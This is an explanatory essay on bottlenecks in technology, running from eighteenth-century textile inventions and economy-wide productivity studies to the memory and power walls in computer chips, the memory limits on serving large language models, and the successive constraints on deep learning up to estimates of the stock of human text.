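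**Cleaning, 1793.** The mills needed more raw cotton, but the variety that grew best across most of the American South had seeds that clung to the fibre. Eli Whitney, a recent graduate staying on a Georgia plantation, heard visitors agree that a machine to clean it would be valuable, and he built the cotton gin. He told his father that one man could clean ten times as much cotton with it as by any earlier method. The gin made cotton profitable across the South, and slavery expanded with it. Neither Whitney nor Cartwright worked in the trade, but both learned of the shortage from people who did, so a bottleneck can also attract outsiders.

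**Bleaching, 1785 to 1799.** Bleachers used to treat cloth with lye and sour milk and leave it in fields for weeks or months. Claude Berthollet showed in 1785 that chlorine could whiten cloth, and Charles Tennant's bleaching powder (1799) made the method practical and cut the time to days. Of the cases here, this one has the weakest evidence that faster spinning prompted the invention. Bleachers had already begun to replace sour milk with sulphuric acid in the 1750s, before the spinning jenny, and Berthollet was a chemist studying a recently discovered gas.

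### Does the record of inventions fit?

In *Theories of Technological Progress and the British Textile Industry*, O'Brien, Griffiths and Hunt tested whether each imbalance between stages of production set off a search for its remedy. They examined patents, the records of bodies that sponsored invention, and the backgrounds of about 2,500 people. If imbalances had prompted these searches, inventions should have clustered at one stage and then at the next. They found no such clusters in the eighteenth century.

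They also doubted the first link. The jenny came about thirty years after Kay's patent, and the shuttle helped much less with narrow cloth, which included most Lancashire cottons. Few cotton weavers there used it before Hargreaves built the jenny. Lewis Paul had patented a spinning machine in 1738, only five years after Kay's patent, and Arkwright's water frame drew on Paul's machine. Manufacturers would have welcomed cheaper yarn at any time, so demand for it doesn't explain why the successful machines arrived in the 1760s.

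The missing clusters are weaker evidence than they seem. Nobody knows what share of inventions the records captured, and a simple count gives the jenny the same weight as a patent from the same year for hosiery for people with gout. O'Brien and colleagues themselves warn that such totals are a poor measure of technical progress. The counts suggest that inventors as a group didn't move from one stage to the next, but they can't rule out that a shortage prompted a particular machine. Hargreaves does seem to have responded partly to trouble finding spinners, but in one branch of Lancashire's cotton trade rather than across the whole industry.

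A related dispute concerns when textile invention accelerated. Griffiths, Hunt and O'Brien (1992), in *Inventive Activity in the British Textile Industry, 1700–1800*, separated inventions by type and dated the acceleration to the 1790s, after the famous spinning machines. They described earlier growth as Smithian, meaning that it came from larger markets and a finer division of labour. Sullivan (1995) replied in *Patent Counts and Textile Invention*, citing his own finding that patented invention had accelerated within industries during the eighteenth century. Neither date would settle whether shortages caused the inventions.

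### The danger of hindsight

A bottleneck can easily appear to have caused the invention that removed it. If major inventions had been spread at random across cleaning, spinning, weaving and bleaching, three quarters of them would still have followed an invention at a different stage, and a historian could have described each of those as a response to the one before. The seven inventions from the flying shuttle to bleaching powder give six steps, and four of them move to a different stage. Chance would give an average of 4.5. The order of the inventions is therefore no evidence that one caused the next.

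Rosenberg's choice of examples adds to the problem, because most are imbalances that somebody corrected. He admitted that historical examples "by themselves prove nothing", and he mentions an exception in a note. Sixteenth-century armourers tried to keep up with firearms, but armour that could stop a bullet was too heavy to wear. One suit from 1588 weighed over 100 pounds without its leg pieces, and by the mid-seventeenth century most infantry wore nothing stronger than a leather jerkin. Cotton picking is another exception. After Whitney invented the gin, planters could clean far more cotton than their workers could pick. Inventors patented picking machines from 1850, but none succeeded commercially until the 1940s, about 150 years after the gin.

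A fair test would start with the bottlenecks that people named at the time, including those nobody solved, and check whether inventors improved these stages sooner than similar stages that weren't limiting anything. Without such a test, dated records of an inventor's search are better evidence than the order in which inventions appeared. Henry Bessemer had designed a powerful new gun, and trials in France around 22 December 1854 convinced him that ordinary cast iron was too weak for it. By 10 January 1855 he had applied for a patent on a way to improve the metal, and his search eventually led to his process for making cheap steel. The bottleneck started this search, but it can't explain why Bessemer succeeded where others would have failed.

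### Imbalance across a whole economy

Economists have recently looked for the same effect in data on hundreds of industries. Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2024), in *Bottlenecks*, asked why American productivity growth had been disappointing while computing and electronics advanced so quickly. They hypothesized that suppliers' advances are complements, so a carmaker with excellent software and sensors still can't build a good electric car without a good battery.

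They used data on 462 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2007, and on another 42 industries from 1987. For each five-year period they calculated how fast an industry's suppliers had raised their productivity, giving more weight to the suppliers on which it spent more. They then compared the industry's own productivity growth with the average and the variance of its suppliers' growth. The variance measures how unequal the suppliers' progress was. If two equally important suppliers both improve by 5%, it is zero. If one improves by 10% and the other not at all, the average is still 5% but the variance is higher. Their basic estimate for manufacturing was

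industry's growth = 0.81 × suppliers' average growth − 0.74 × variance of suppliers' growth + effects common to the period

Doubling the variance was associated with about 0.9 percentage points less productivity growth. In their model, faster progress in computer chips still helps the industries that buy them, as any supplier's improvement does, but the same total progress helps more when it is spread evenly across suppliers.

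The variance of productivity growth across manufacturing roughly tripled after the mid-1970s, and computers and electronics accounted for much of the rise. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that if progress had remained as even across suppliers as in 1977–87, manufacturing productivity growth in 1997–2007 would have been 6.5% instead of 3.3%. They call this figure suggestive and far from definitive.

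An industry and its suppliers might have suffered the same shocks. To reduce this risk, Acemoglu and colleagues predicted American suppliers' progress from that of the same industries in France, Germany and Britain, and got a similar estimate, although the European figures were rather weak predictors. They also found that higher future variance among an industry's suppliers didn't predict lower current growth in that industry, as it might have if some slow-moving trend lay behind both. Patents gave a similar result at first, with less growth in fields that drew on unevenly advancing ones. But when they left out the broad patent class that includes computers, the estimated effect shrank from −0.96 to −0.10, which was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The patent evidence may therefore reflect something particular to computing.

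The most serious challenge concerns the productivity data. Fernald and Piga (2023), in *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, point out that the dataset looks very different from others and that the analysis doesn't explain the main changes in American productivity growth, including the mid-1990s speed-up. Correcting one anomaly in the data strengthened the original result. But when they repeated the analysis with better data on broader industries, unbalanced innovation was, "if anything, good for growth". This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because broad categories can hide imbalances between the narrower industries inside them. But the doubling of manufacturing growth is too uncertain to use as an estimate of how much bottlenecks slow growth.

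### How quickly do imbalances correct themselves?

The rise in variance is a reason to doubt that invention removes bottlenecks quickly. If slow industries had attracted enough invention to catch up within a few years, the differences should not have stayed so large for decades. Some of the differences may be unavoidable, because electronics may have been easier to improve than chemicals or turbines. In that case, moving researchers to the slower industries would have made progress more even but could have reduced the total.

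Markets may also reward the wrong work. In the model Acemoglu and colleagues use, an industry earns nothing extra when its progress makes innovation easier for its customers. They leave open whether markets tend to clear bottlenecks or make them worse. The incentive is much stronger when the person with the problem can pay the person who solves it. James Watt's steam engine needed an accurately bored cylinder, so Watt was a ready customer for John Wilkinson, whose boring mill could make one.

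The solution to a bottleneck can depend on a different market, as it did with batteries. Heavy, low-capacity batteries held back electric cars for most of the twentieth century. Researchers invented the lithium-ion battery in 1973 and refined it in the 1980s, but Sony first sold it in 1991 for portable electronics, and the first Toyota Prius still used an older type in 1997. Carmakers eventually benefited from a battery that video camera buyers had helped pay for.

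The delays in these cases range from about a decade for lathes to 150 years for a cotton picker, with an effective power loom taking fifty. Engineers could redesign a lathe with methods they already had, but a picking machine had to handle a delicate crop that ripened unevenly. A shortage can raise the reward for solving a problem without making the problem easier. Acemoglu and colleagues nevertheless draw a hopeful prediction from their model, which they admit may be rash. If the lagging industries catch up, productivity across the economy should rise rapidly, because advances already made elsewhere would finally be usable.

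## What limited computers once processors were fast?

In the American productivity data, the computer and electronics industry improved faster than the others, but progress inside the computer was uneven too. In the early 1990s, processor speeds were rising much faster than the speeds of the memory chips that supplied their data. A decade later, heat stopped processors from running any faster. Engineers call these limits the memory wall and the power wall.

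### The memory wall

A processor works in steps called clock cycles. It keeps the data it needs most in a cache, a small and fast memory on the same chip, and the rest in main memory, which consists of larger and slower chips called DRAM. If the data isn't in the cache, the processor has a "miss" and must fetch it from main memory. Wulf and McKee (1995), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, worked out how much these misses would cost if processors kept improving faster than DRAM:

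average access time = p × (cache time) + (1 − p) × (memory time)

Here p is the share of requests that the cache can supply. Wulf and McKee assumed a perfect cache, which misses only when a program asks for data for the first time. They put such misses at 1% of requests and assumed that main memory (DRAM) was initially 4 times slower than the cache. They also assumed that processors and their caches would become 80% faster every year, and DRAM 7% faster. A cache access would therefore always take one cycle, but the number of cycles needed to access main memory would grow by a factor of 1.80/1.07, or about 1.68, each year.

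| Year | Cycles for a trip to main memory | Average cycles per access |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4 | 1.03 |
| 2000 | 54 | 1.52 |
| 2005 | 726 | 8.25 |
| 2010 | about 9,800 | 98.8 |

They put the wall at an average memory access time of five cycles, because at least one in five instructions in most programs uses memory. Suppose a processor completes one instruction per cycle and can carry on with other instructions while it waits for data. Five instructions then take five cycles and need memory once. The processor limits the program's speed until the average access takes more than five cycles. After that, the processor runs out of other work and has to wait for memory, and a faster processor would spend more cycles waiting.

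On these assumptions, computers would hit the memory wall around 2004. Cutting cache misses from 1% to 0.2% would delay this by only about three years. But Wulf and McKee pointed out that every earlier forecast of an end to faster computers had failed because of some unstated assumption, and wrote that theirs was "probably wrong too".

In *The Memory Wall Fallacy*, Anton Ertl identified the fixed miss rate as the faulty assumption. The number of first-time misses depends on how much data a program uses and hardly on how long it runs. A program that makes 100 million requests for a million pieces of data has a first-time miss rate of 1%. If it runs ten times as long on the same data, the rate is 0.1%. Ertl estimated the total delay by dividing the memory a program uses by memory bandwidth, the amount of data memory can deliver per second. On the fast machines of the time, this came to a few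 seconds at most. He accepted that the gap between processor and memory speeds was growing and would slow some programs, but not that every program would eventually hit the memory wall.

Real caches also miss because they are too small to hold everything, and engineers found several ways to reduce the resulting delays. They made caches larger and fetched more neighbouring data from memory at a time, going from 16 bytes on Intel's 486 to 128 on the Pentium 4. Prefetching, in which the processor predicts what data it will need and requests it early, hides the delay but still has to move the data, so it can't help when the connection to memory is already full. Programmers also rewrote software to reuse data while it was in the cache. For example, a program can multiply two large tables of numbers one small square block at a time. With blocks of 100 by 100, it can use each number about 100 times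 per fetch from memory.

The forecast was right about the direction but much too fast. *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2013) uses a model based on Intel's 2008 Nehalem processor, in which reaching main memory takes 426 cycles and reaching the nearest cache takes 3. Wulf and McKee's growth rates imply about 3,500 cycles for main memory by 2008. With 426 cycles, their formula gives an average access time of 5.3 cycles at a 1% miss rate, which is just past the wall, and 1.9 at 0.2%. Whether a program hit the wall therefore depended on how well it used the cache, as Ertl had argued. The gap grew more slowly than forecast because processors had reached a limit of their own.

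### The power wall

For about three decades, engineers made transistors smaller according to rules that Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues published in 1974. Each generation cut a transistor's length and width by 30%, which halved its area, so twice as many fitted on a chip. The engineers lowered the voltage by 30% as well. Smaller transistors also switch faster, so the clock could run about 40% faster. The power that a transistor uses for switching is proportional to

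capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

where capacitance measures how much charge it takes to raise the voltage by a given amount. Under Dennard's rules, power per transistor fell by half while the number of transistors doubled, so a faster chip with twice the transistors produced no more heat.

| Multiplied each generation by | Dennard's rules | Voltage fixed, clock faster | Voltage and clock fixed |
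|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock speed | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Transistors per chip | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Power of the whole chip | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

The voltage stopped falling because transistors leak. A transistor turns on when the voltage passes a threshold, and engineers had to lower this threshold along with the supply voltage. But some current flows even when the transistor is off, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. The insulating layer inside each transistor was also becoming too thin to shrink much further. Dennard's theory omitted both effects because they were negligible in the 1970s. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues estimate that his rules stopped holding at the 90-nanometre generation of chips.

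After that, raising clock speeds by 40% with every generation would have doubled a chip's power consumption each time, as the middle column shows. Manufacturers largely stopped raising clock speeds around 2004, when the fastest chips ran at 3 to 4 billion cycles a second. They used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on each chip.

Several slower cores can do more work than one fast core using the same power. Among the 2008-era designs that Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues compared, the fastest core used 31 watts and the lowest-power core used 1.9. On the curve they fitted to such designs, the fastest core was only about eight times as fast as the lowest-power one. Sixteen low-power cores could therefore do about twice the work of the fastest core for the same power, if a programmer could split the job 16 ways.

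### Many cores and dark silicon

Many programs can't be split so neatly. By Amdahl's law, a program that must do a quarter of its work in sequence can't run more than four times faster, however many cores it uses. In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) asked how much adding cores would help over the next five generations of chips, from 45 to 8 nanometres. They used the term "dark silicon" for the part of a chip that must stay switched off to save power.

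They combined three models. The first projected the size, speed and power of future transistors, using either the industry's optimistic roadmap or a more cautious forecast. The second used data on 152 real processors to estimate the best speed a core could reach for a given area and power. The third estimated how fast 12 highly parallel programs would run on about 800 chip designs, some with a few powerful cores and others with many simple ones. It kept the chip's area and power budget of 125 watts fixed, and picked the best design for each program.

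If performance had doubled with every generation, it would have risen 32-fold. The projected rise was 7.9-fold under the optimistic roadmap and 3.7-fold under the cautious forecast. Under the optimistic roadmap, 21% of a chip would have to be powered off at 22 nanometres, and more than half at 8 nanometres.

To see whether power or sequential work was the tighter limit, the team varied each separately in the optimistic case. When they kept the power budget but assumed that programmers could make 99% of each program parallel, most programs ran about 15 times faster. When they left the programs unchanged and raised the budget to as much as 500 watts, eight of the 12 still ran no more than 10 times faster. They concluded that sequential work was the main cause of the shortfall. One ideal design at 8 nanometres had 442 cores, but 35 were enough for 90% of its speed.

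The optimistic roadmap predicted that clock speeds would rise 3.85-fold by 8 nanometres. That would take Nehalem's 3.2 billion cycles a second to about 12 billion, but no processor that fast went on sale. The cautious forecast implied about 4.3 billion, which is much closer to actual speeds. The estimates of dark silicon are a poor guide to how much of a present-day chip is off, because they came from the optimistic roadmap and because designers can run transistors slowly instead of switching them off.

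Two of the study's assumptions also did not hold for AI chips. One was a fixed power budget. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) lists NVIDIA's A100 of 2020 at 400 watts and its later B200 at 1,000 watts. The B200 does 7.2 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second because it uses 2.5 times as much power and does 2.9 times as much arithmetic per watt.

The other assumption was that chips would use general-purpose cores. Neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplication, which splits into thousands of independent pieces, so sequential work slows them far less than it slows ordinary programs. Matrix multiplication is also regular enough for a specialised circuit to do many multiplications per instruction and reuse numbers while they are on the chip. Reusing them saves a lot of energy, because fetching a number from DRAM takes hundreds of times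 as much energy as multiplying it. Specialised chips made arithmetic much faster and more energy-efficient, which increased the demands on memory.

### The memory wall in AI chips

*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) estimates how fast server hardware improved over 20 years. Every two years, peak arithmetic speed grew 3.0-fold, DRAM bandwidth 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of connections between chips 1.4-fold. Over the whole period, arithmetic became about 60,000 times faster, memory 100 times and the connections 30 times. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports a similar but smaller gap for NVIDIA's chips. Between 2012 and 2022, their 64-bit arithmetic became 80 times faster, while their memory bandwidth grew 17-fold.

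These figures are about bandwidth, whereas Wulf and McKee were concerned with the delay of each access. The numbers an AI chip will need are known well in advance, so it can request them early and hide most of the delay, but it can't hide the time needed to transfer them.

Bandwidth grows slowly partly because of geometry. Manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor and connect them along its edges. A chip with twice the length and width has four times the area for arithmetic but only twice the edge. Designers have fitted more connections into the same length of edge and sent data through each one faster, but wiring and heat limit both.

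The table shows how many 16-bit operations each NVIDIA chip can do in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. The figures for the first four chips come from Patel and Singh, and those for Rubin, the 2026 generation, come from specifications reproduced by Wccftech.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Bandwidth (trillion bytes per second) | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
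| A100 | 312 | 2.0 | 156 |
| H100 | 990 | 3.35 | 296 |
| H200 | 990 | 4.8 | 206 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 8 | 281 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 22 | 182 |

From the A100 to the B200, arithmetic became about seven times faster, while memory bandwidth grew fourfold. But the gap hasn't widened with every chip. The H200 is an H100 with better memory, and Rubin has 2.75 times the B200's bandwidth but only 1.8 times its 16-bit arithmetic speed. The comparison also depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Tom's Hardware lists Rubin at 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for training, which is 3.5 to 4 times the B200's rate without skipping zeros. In this format, arithmetic speed is still growing faster than memory bandwidth.

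### One token from a 70-billion-parameter model

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, an ordinary model multiplies every one of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, by a value that depends on the text so far, then adds up the results. That takes about two operations per weight. The weights are far too large to fit in the cache, so the chip has to read them all from memory again for the next token. Ertl's calculation, data divided by bandwidth, still gives the delay, but this delay recurs with every token, while the one he calculated occurs once per program.

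A model with 70 billion two-byte weights can run on an H200, which NVIDIA lists with 141 billion bytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 4.8 trillion bytes per second. NVIDIA also lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but that rate requires half the weights to be zero in a regular pattern. For ordinary weights, the rate is about 990 trillion.

- Reading the weights: 140 billion bytes / 4.8 trillion per second = 29 milliseconds
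- Doing the arithmetic: 140 billion operations / 990 trillion per second = 0.14 milliseconds

Reading takes about 200 times as long as the arithmetic. The chip can do both at once, so reading time alone limits it to 34 tokens per second, and its arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time. Doubling the bandwidth would therefore double the output, but doubling the speed of the arithmetic would not increase it. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of two bytes would quadruple the limit, as much as bandwidth grew between the A100 and the B200.

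Real chips fall short of this limit, and the fastest ones can fall furthest short. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested models of 7 to 8 billion weights with a single user and found that NVIDIA's cheaper L4 reached about 81% of its peak memory bandwidth, but the H100 only 27%. Producing a token takes many small programs, and an ordinary processor has to start each one. The H100 finishes each program so quickly that starting the next becomes a large part of the total time. Another 2026 paper, *RPU*, measured 32% when a model was split across several H100s, because each chip's piece was too small to keep its memory busy. The H100 also used only 34% of its power limit while generating text, so power wasn't the constraint.

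### Serving many users at once

An operator can use the idle arithmetic capacity by batching, or producing the next token for many users at once. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for everyone. On the H200, 200 users would need about 29 milliseconds of arithmetic, the same as the time to read the weights. If nothing else took up memory, the chip could serve about 200 users in the time it takes to serve one. Reading a user's prompt is similarly efficient because the model can process all the prompt's tokens together, and arithmetic is then often the limit.

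But each user's conversation also needs its own memory. The model stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens in a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for every new token. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, Patel and Singh calculate that this cache takes 1.3 billion bytes for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens. The H200 in the example has only 1 billion bytes left after storing the weights, so it couldn't hold the cache for even one such conversation.

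If the operator stores each weight in one byte, the weights shrink by half to 70 billion bytes, and the chip can use its faster 8-bit arithmetic. That leaves room for about 52 users with conversations of this length. To generate the next token for every user, the chip has to read the weights once and each user's cache once.

| Users | Reading weights (ms) | Reading caches (ms) | Arithmetic on weights (ms) | Tokens per second, all users |
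|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.07 | 67 |
| 10 | 14.6 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 575 |
| 50 | 14.6 | 14.0 | 3.5 | 1,750 |

Fifty users together get 26 times as many tokens as one user, although each gets text at about half the speed. The chip runs out of memory for more users while its arithmetic units are still mostly idle. *TileLens* (2026) also explains that batching spreads each read of the weights over more users until memory capacity prevents further gains. Longer conversations fill the memory with far fewer users. At 128,000 tokens, a single cache takes 43 billion bytes, and the chip has room for only one user.

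Batching also changes which improvements are worth making. Halving the weights again, to half a byte each, would nearly double the speed for one user. For fifty users it would raise output by only a third, because reading their caches would take as long as before. The freed memory would, however, leave room for more users.

Model designers have therefore worked to shrink the cache. In the older Llama 2 7B, every attention head, a part of the model that looks back at earlier text, stores its own results. In the 70B model, groups of heads share results, so its cache for the same conversation is smaller than the 7B model's, though the model is ten times larger. Programmers have also returned to working in small blocks. FlashAttention, a widely used program, does this to avoid writing a large table of intermediate results to memory.

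Other methods use spare arithmetic capacity to reduce the demands on memory. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. When several guesses are right, the large model produces several tokens for one reading of its weights. Wulf and McKee had asked whether computers could trade calculation for storage, and developers now do this when they train models. Gholami and colleagues report that discarding some intermediate results and recalculating them later can reduce the memory used for intermediate results to as little as a fifth, with 20% more arithmetic.

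Some recent changes have made the memory problem worse. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, which saves arithmetic, but all of the weights have to stay in memory. Reasoning models write long passages before they answer, so their caches grow.

Hardware designers can increase bandwidth by giving up capacity. Groq, a chip company, stored everything in the fast type of memory that other chips use for caches. Each of its chips has a bandwidth of about 80 trillion bytes per second, ten times the B200's, but holds only 230 million bytes. Serving a 70-billion-parameter model took about 576 of them, which gave each user roughly 300 tokens per second. Ma and Patterson note that Groq and Cerebras, which made a similar choice, both later had to add external DRAM because models had become too large for the memory on their chips.

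Ma and Patterson favour stacks of flash memory, which could hold about ten times as much as HBM and deliver data at a similar rate. Flash wears out with frequent writing, so it would suit a model's weights, which don't change during use, but not users' caches. A different kind of language model could also move the limit back to arithmetic. Diffusion models produce all the tokens of a passage together and then refine them over several rounds. Ma and Patterson say these models increase only the demand for computing.

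## Which input limited deep learning at each stage from 2006 to 2026?

Faster chips made large neural networks affordable, but a network also needs a training method that works, examples to learn from and a way to check its answers. Each of these limited deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, at some point between 2006 and 2026. In the usual account, these limits came one after another.

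| Period | Limit | What relieved it |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Methods for training many layers | Layer-by-layer pretraining |
| 2009–2010 | Processor speed | Graphics chips |
| 2012 | Labelled images | ImageNet |
| 2015 | Number of layers that could be trained | Batch normalisation, residual connections |
| 2017 | Reading text one word at a time | The transformer |
| 2020 | Computing power | Bigger budgets, guided by scaling laws |
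| 2022 | Too little text for each model | The Chinchilla rule |
| 2024 onward | The stock of human text | Tasks that a program can check |
| 2025–2026 | Chips, memory, electricity, hard tests | Only partly relieved |

Most of these limits were real, but several overlapped, and some remedies removed a different limit from the one their inventors meant to remove.

### Training methods and processor speed, 2006 to 2010

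A network learns by backpropagation, in which a program compares the network's answer with the correct one, works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights. The program multiplies the error signal by another factor at every layer. If that factor is typically a half, the signal is 256 times weaker after eight layers, and the first layers hardly learn. Hinton, Osindero and Teh avoided this problem in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (2006) by training one layer at a time. Each layer learned, without labels, to model the patterns in the output of the layer below. A slower procedure then adjusted the whole network.

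Deep unsupervised learning worked, but processors were too slow to use it on a large scale. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) listed recent networks with 1.6 to 3.8 million weights. They wanted to train 100 million, which would have taken several weeks. Power limits had stopped ordinary processors from getting much faster, so they used a graphics card with 240 small cores, designed for video games. It trained single layers 12 to 72 times faster than a two-core processor, although another version of the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 55. Training 45 million weights on a million examples took 29 minutes instead of more than a day.

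The next limit in the same experiments was moving data between the computer's main memory and the card. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers took about 20 milliseconds, but only 0.5% of that time was spent calculating, and the rest was spent moving data. The team therefore kept all the weights on the card throughout training and sent examples to it in large batches.

A year later, *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) showed that plain backpropagation could do as well as pretraining. A network with 12 million weights, trained on a graphics card, misread 35 of the 10,000 handwritten digits in a standard test called MNIST. The best earlier result, from a pretrained network, was 39 errors, a difference that could easily be chance. Training took 114 hours. The card ran backpropagation about 40 times faster than an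 ordinary processor, so the same run would otherwise have taken about six months, and few researchers would have waited that long to test a method with a bad reputation.

At least for this problem, the apparent need for a new method was therefore mostly a need for faster computers. *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a member of the team, also credits the record mainly to computing power. But data mattered too. The program stretched and rotated the 60,000 training images afresh on every pass, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice.

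### Labelled images, 2012

Stretching an image of a handwritten 7 produces another believable 7, but new photographs of a thousand kinds of object are harder to make this way. ImageNet's creators collected millions of real photographs from the web and paid online workers to label them. The 2012 ImageNet contest used about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described the winning network, which had 60 million weights. The correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

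A rough calculation suggests that labels were still scarce. Choosing one category out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels supplied about 12 million bits to set 60 million weights. With so few bits per weight, a network can memorise its examples instead of learning what they have in common. To prevent this, the team cropped and mirrored the photographs and randomly switched off half the units in some layers during training. But they said the network's size was limited mainly by the memory on their graphics cards and by how long they were willing to train it. It ran on two cards with 3 billion bytes of memory each and took five to six days to train.

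In the same year, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues at Google tried to do without labels. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2012), they trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million unlabelled images, using 16,000 cores across 1,000 machines for three days. Unlabelled images had been plentiful for years, but according to the paper, researchers usually cut down both their datasets and their models so that training would finish in a practical time. Slow processors had therefore made data look less useful than it was.

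### Depth, 2015

The 2012 network had eight layers of weights, and by 2014 the best networks had about twenty. Adding more layers made them worse. In 2015, researchers at Microsoft reported that a 56-layer network made more errors than a 20-layer one, even on the images it had trained on. This is unusually clear evidence that the training method was the limit, because too little data would have produced good results on the training images and poor results on new ones. A deeper network can in principle match a shallower one, since the extra layers could pass their input along unchanged, but backpropagation failed to find even that solution.

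Two methods introduced in 2015 made deep networks easier to train. Batch normalisation, from Google, rescales the numbers passing between layers to keep them within a steady range. It let one image network match its earlier accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps. Residual connections, from Microsoft, add each block's input to its output. A block that adds nothing therefore passes its input on unchanged, and the error signal has a direct path back to the first layers. Microsoft used these connections to train a 152-layer network and won the 2015 ImageNet contest with an error rate of 3.57%.

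Experiments on small models can understate the value of improvements of this kind. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that better normalisation cut the computing needed for small language models by a factor of less than two, but models of that size would have trained without it. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) argues that the main achievement of research on model design was to make larger amounts of computing usable at all, because training becomes unstable as networks grow.

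### Reading text in parallel, 2017

The standard design for language was the LSTM, a network that reads one word at a time and updates a running summary. Each step needs the result of the one before, so a 1,000-word passage takes 1,000 steps however many cores the chip has. This is the sequential work in Amdahl's law, and it left much of a graphics chip idle. Google's transformer (2017) lets each word draw directly on the others, so the chip can process every word of a passage at once during training.

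*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, compared 103 transformers with 127 other language models. They estimated that switching to the transformer was equivalent to having about seven times as much computing, or to nearly two years of the field's usual progress in algorithms. This figure measures the arithmetic needed to reach a given accuracy, but not the ability to spread that arithmetic over thousands of cores. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too low if the transformer made it easier to use more computing effectively.

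### Computing power, 2020

Once developers could put almost any amount of computing to work, they needed to know whether it was worth buying. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws for language models. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because no one can predict text perfectly, and the rest falls steadily as computing grows:

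avoidable loss ∝ (computing)^(−a)

Gundlach and colleagues measured the exponent a at 0.093 and cite other estimates between 0.092 and 0.154. If a is 0.1, ten times as much computing removes about a fifth of the avoidable loss, and halving that loss takes about 1,000 times as much. These gains were small for the computing added, but they were predictable and showed no sign of levelling off over the range Kaplan's team tested, provided the model and its training text grew as well. The steady improvement showed that computing was limiting these models. Developers responded by spending more, and the computing used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year.

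### The Chinchilla rule, 2022

A developer with a fixed computing budget can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, two to make the prediction and four to work backwards from the error. So if N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens,

computing = 6 × N × D

Kaplan's team had advised spending most of any increase on a larger model. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion weights but trained on only 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per weight. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found that the model and the text should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens per weight. Substituting D = 20N gives

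computing = 120 × N², so N = √(computing / 120)

For a budget of 10²⁴ operations, N is the square root of 8.3 × 10²¹, or about 91 billion weights, and D is 20 times that, or 1.8 trillion tokens. GPT-3's budget of about 3 × 10²³ operations would have produced a better model with 51 billion weights and a trillion tokens. DeepMind tested the rule by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used roughly the same amount of computation but had four times as many weights and trained on only 300 billion tokens.

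Data limited models like Gopher because developers were following a rule that left plenty of available text unused. Goldratt would have called this a policy constraint. Later researchers traced the rule's error to Kaplan's small models, to his leaving out some of their weights, and to a setting that his team kept the same for every run. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that switching to the new rule was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much computing at 2023 budgets, but made almost no difference at the sizes Kaplan had tested. They assume that developers had followed the old rule, which isn't certain for many models.

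### The stock of human text

The new rule made developers use text much faster. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compared this demand with supply and predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026. A 2024 revision raised the estimate of usable text, partly because other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than hand-picked collections.

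The revised estimate starts from about 250 billion web pages in Google's index. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and roughly four bytes per token, these pages hold about 510 trillion tokens after allowing for uncertainty in each figure, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10% to 40% of this text is good enough to use, but training on it several times can have the same effect as having three to five times as much text. Using 20% and four times as the middle values gives an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens (510 trillion × 0.2 × 4).

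| Training operations | Weights | Tokens | Share of effective stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 0.5% |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 650 billion | 13 trillion | 3% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.0 trillion | 41 trillion | 10% |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 20 trillion | 410 trillion | 100% |

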